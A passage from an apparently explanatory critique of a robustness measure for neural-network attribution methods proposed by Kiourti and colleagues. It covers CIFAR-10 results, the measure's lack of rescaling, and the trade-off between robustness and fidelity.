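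Even with the condition, the result still depends on the network. The two inputs in the $\max$ example have identical outputs, so they satisfy the condition for any $\tau$, but the saliency map reverses between them. The same method would get a perfect score on a linear model.

As evidence for their measure, Kiourti and colleagues trained a more accurate and a less accurate network on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. Their measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks, whereas an older measure, which uses nearby training images, ranked Integrated Gradients last for one CIFAR-10 network and fourth for the other. They hoped for a constant order, but their measure does not rescale the attribution maps, so doubling all of a method's scores would double its measured instability. Since different methods give scores of very different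 sizes, the order could stay the same simply because some methods always produce larger scores.

Kiourti and colleagues also measured fidelity, the correlation between the total attribution of a random set of pixels and the fall in the class score when those pixels are replaced. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had low robustness and higher fidelity. They ask whether there is a trade-off between robustness and fidelity. There must be one at the extreme, because a method that returned the same map for every image would get a perfect robustness score.
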